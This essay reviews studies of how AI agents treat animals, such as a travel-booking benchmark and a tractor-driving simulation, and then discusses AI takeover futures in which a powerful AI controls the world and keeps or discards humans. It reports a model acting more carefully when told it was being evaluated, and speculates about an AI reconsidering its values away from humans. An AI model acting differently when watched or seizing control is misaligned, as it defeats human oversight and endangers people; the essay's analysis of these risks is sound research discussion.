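A model gives up nothing by answering a survey. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents on 13 kinds of request, such as one for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Each list of options included at least one that exploited animals, which the researchers made the best match for the request. An agent choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst two did so 19% of the time.

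The models were giving customers what they seemed to ask for, so these scores don't show that the models wanted to harm animals. When the instructions described a travel company that favours trips good for people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models also did better on activities that people have publicly criticised. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. This fits the idea that models learn concern for animals from human arguments, and learn little where people haven't argued much.

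A second test, *HarvestBench* by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), measures whether models will use fuel to spare animals. Nine models drive tractors around a simulated farm to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel, or swerve, which usually uses 2 units from a tank of about 200. Hitting a rock uses 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they understood the controls.

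The models were never instructed to protect animals. In one version of the instructions, they were told that their score would depend partly on whether they behaved as moral agents, and the other version left this out. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over an animal in their path.

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
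| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Most of these models can clearly recognize that a moral agent wouldn't run over a pig to save a little fuel, but without the reminder, they still did it. The reasoning from DeepSeek's model included the question of whether it was supposed to avoid the animals, followed by the observation that the instructions mentioned no penalty.

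This doesn't refute Christiano, because 2 units is about 1% of a tank, and an agent willing to use only a millionth of its resources on a pig wouldn't use that much. But about 22% of the time, swerving took no extra fuel. Three of the models drove over every animal they met when nobody mentioned morality, so they must have done so even in those cases. The main reason for caution is that this was a game with no real animals, and a person playing it might have done the same.

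Even with the reminder, the models spared animals inconsistently. All nine killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and Brazilek and colleagues suspect that they were partly protecting the farmer's property. That motive would do little to protect humans, who are nobody's property. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17% of the animals when the penalty for swerving was 1 unit and 38.7% when it was 8. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor worked raised its rate from about 3% to 18%, while irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect on the one model the researchers tested it on.

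*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes watching how a strong AI treats weaker machines. For example, a household robot could share a home with a clumsy cleaning robot and a toy that keeps breaking down, and earn rewards only for how well the household runs. The paper reports no results. Oddly, under its formal criterion, an AI passes only if it uses and controls the weaker agents as well as caring for them, as humans do with animals.

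### What developers want, and what power might change

Developers aim for much more than slight kindness. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". OpenAI wants models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models should behave.

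The whaling convention of 1946 showed that stating an aim doesn't achieve it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. The company also wants Claude to put safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, ahead of its other ethical values, in case the attempt to give Claude good values fails. This is a sensible precaution, but it protects people only if Claude still prioritizes safety when that attempt has failed.

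Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of how an AI with great power would behave. The tractor models changed their conduct when a few lines of their instructions changed. The share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over was 19% in one run, 10% when the researchers told it that this was an evaluation, and under 1% when they told it that the animals counted toward its score. An AI that ran the world without rivals might have nobody to write its instructions or score it. Humans show a similar gap between principle and practice, as with the ethics professors who condemned eating mammals but ate mammal meat at dinner.

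A powerful AI would also face choices that no current model has had. Nobody can safely test what a system does when it could take everything, so developers have to extrapolate from how it handles smaller temptations. It might also reconsider its values. Oliver Habryka, who joined the debate between Christiano and Soares, suspects that an AI reflecting on kindness would see no reason to favour existing humans over better minds it could create. Christiano's reply about ordinary people applies here too, since most parents don't want to replace their children with nicer ones, but this is evidence about humans and may not hold for an AI.

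### Alive, in a reserve or in charge

"Humans survive" could describe very different futures. An AI would use the fewest resources by scanning people's brains and running them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take a trillionth of what it has. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, but the AI could do it in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Leaving the Earth intact would take still more, though probably under a billionth. An AI that was slightly kind might be willing to do any of these, but it might choose the one that used the fewest resources.

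A reserve the size of the Earth could be pleasant. Most people care far more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies, so they would find a reserve far better than extinction. Soares cares a great deal about the galaxies, so he sees less difference between the two outcomes. Greenblatt, who thinks extinction is unlikely, agrees that humans would have lost their power and that this loss would probably make the future much worse.

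In a flourishing future under human control, people could change their minds about how to live and act on it. An AI can't give people that freedom by setting aside a slightly larger share of its resources, because they would still depend on the AI continuing to want them there. The bison in Yellowstone have plenty of land and federal protection, but people who have nothing against bison in general still shoot some that leave the park.
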